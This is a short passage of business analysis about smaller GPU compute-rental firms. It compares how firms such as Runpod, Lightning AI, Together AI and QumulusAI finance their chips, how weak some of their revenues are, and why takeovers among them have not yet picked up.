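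Some smaller firms have avoided most of the problem by owning fewer chips or borrowing less. Second Order by TKN describes three such firms. Runpod rents out machines that sit in its partners' data centers. Lightning AI says it bought its GPUs outright. Together AI's investors put $800 million into the company and pay separately for more than 500 megawatts of computing capacity. These firms need fewer lenders, but Runpod can grow only as fast as its partners allow, and Lightning AI only as fast as its own cash allows.

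Other companies have little to offer a lender. ChronoScale spent $45.6 million to earn $41.5 million of revenue in the quarter to the end of August. QumulusAI reported signed contracts worth $523.4 million after billing $6.7 million in a quarter, so it has to build a lot before it can collect most of that money. By early November, work on electrical switchgear had interrupted billing for the first 20 megawatts of one WhiteFiber site.

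Firms like these could eventually sell themselves to a larger rival. Gartner predicted a loss of independence, but on 8 December Ad Valorem wrote that this had yet to show up in takeovers, so a wave of them had probably not begun. Buyers also have difficulty raising money, and they can wait for prices to fall.
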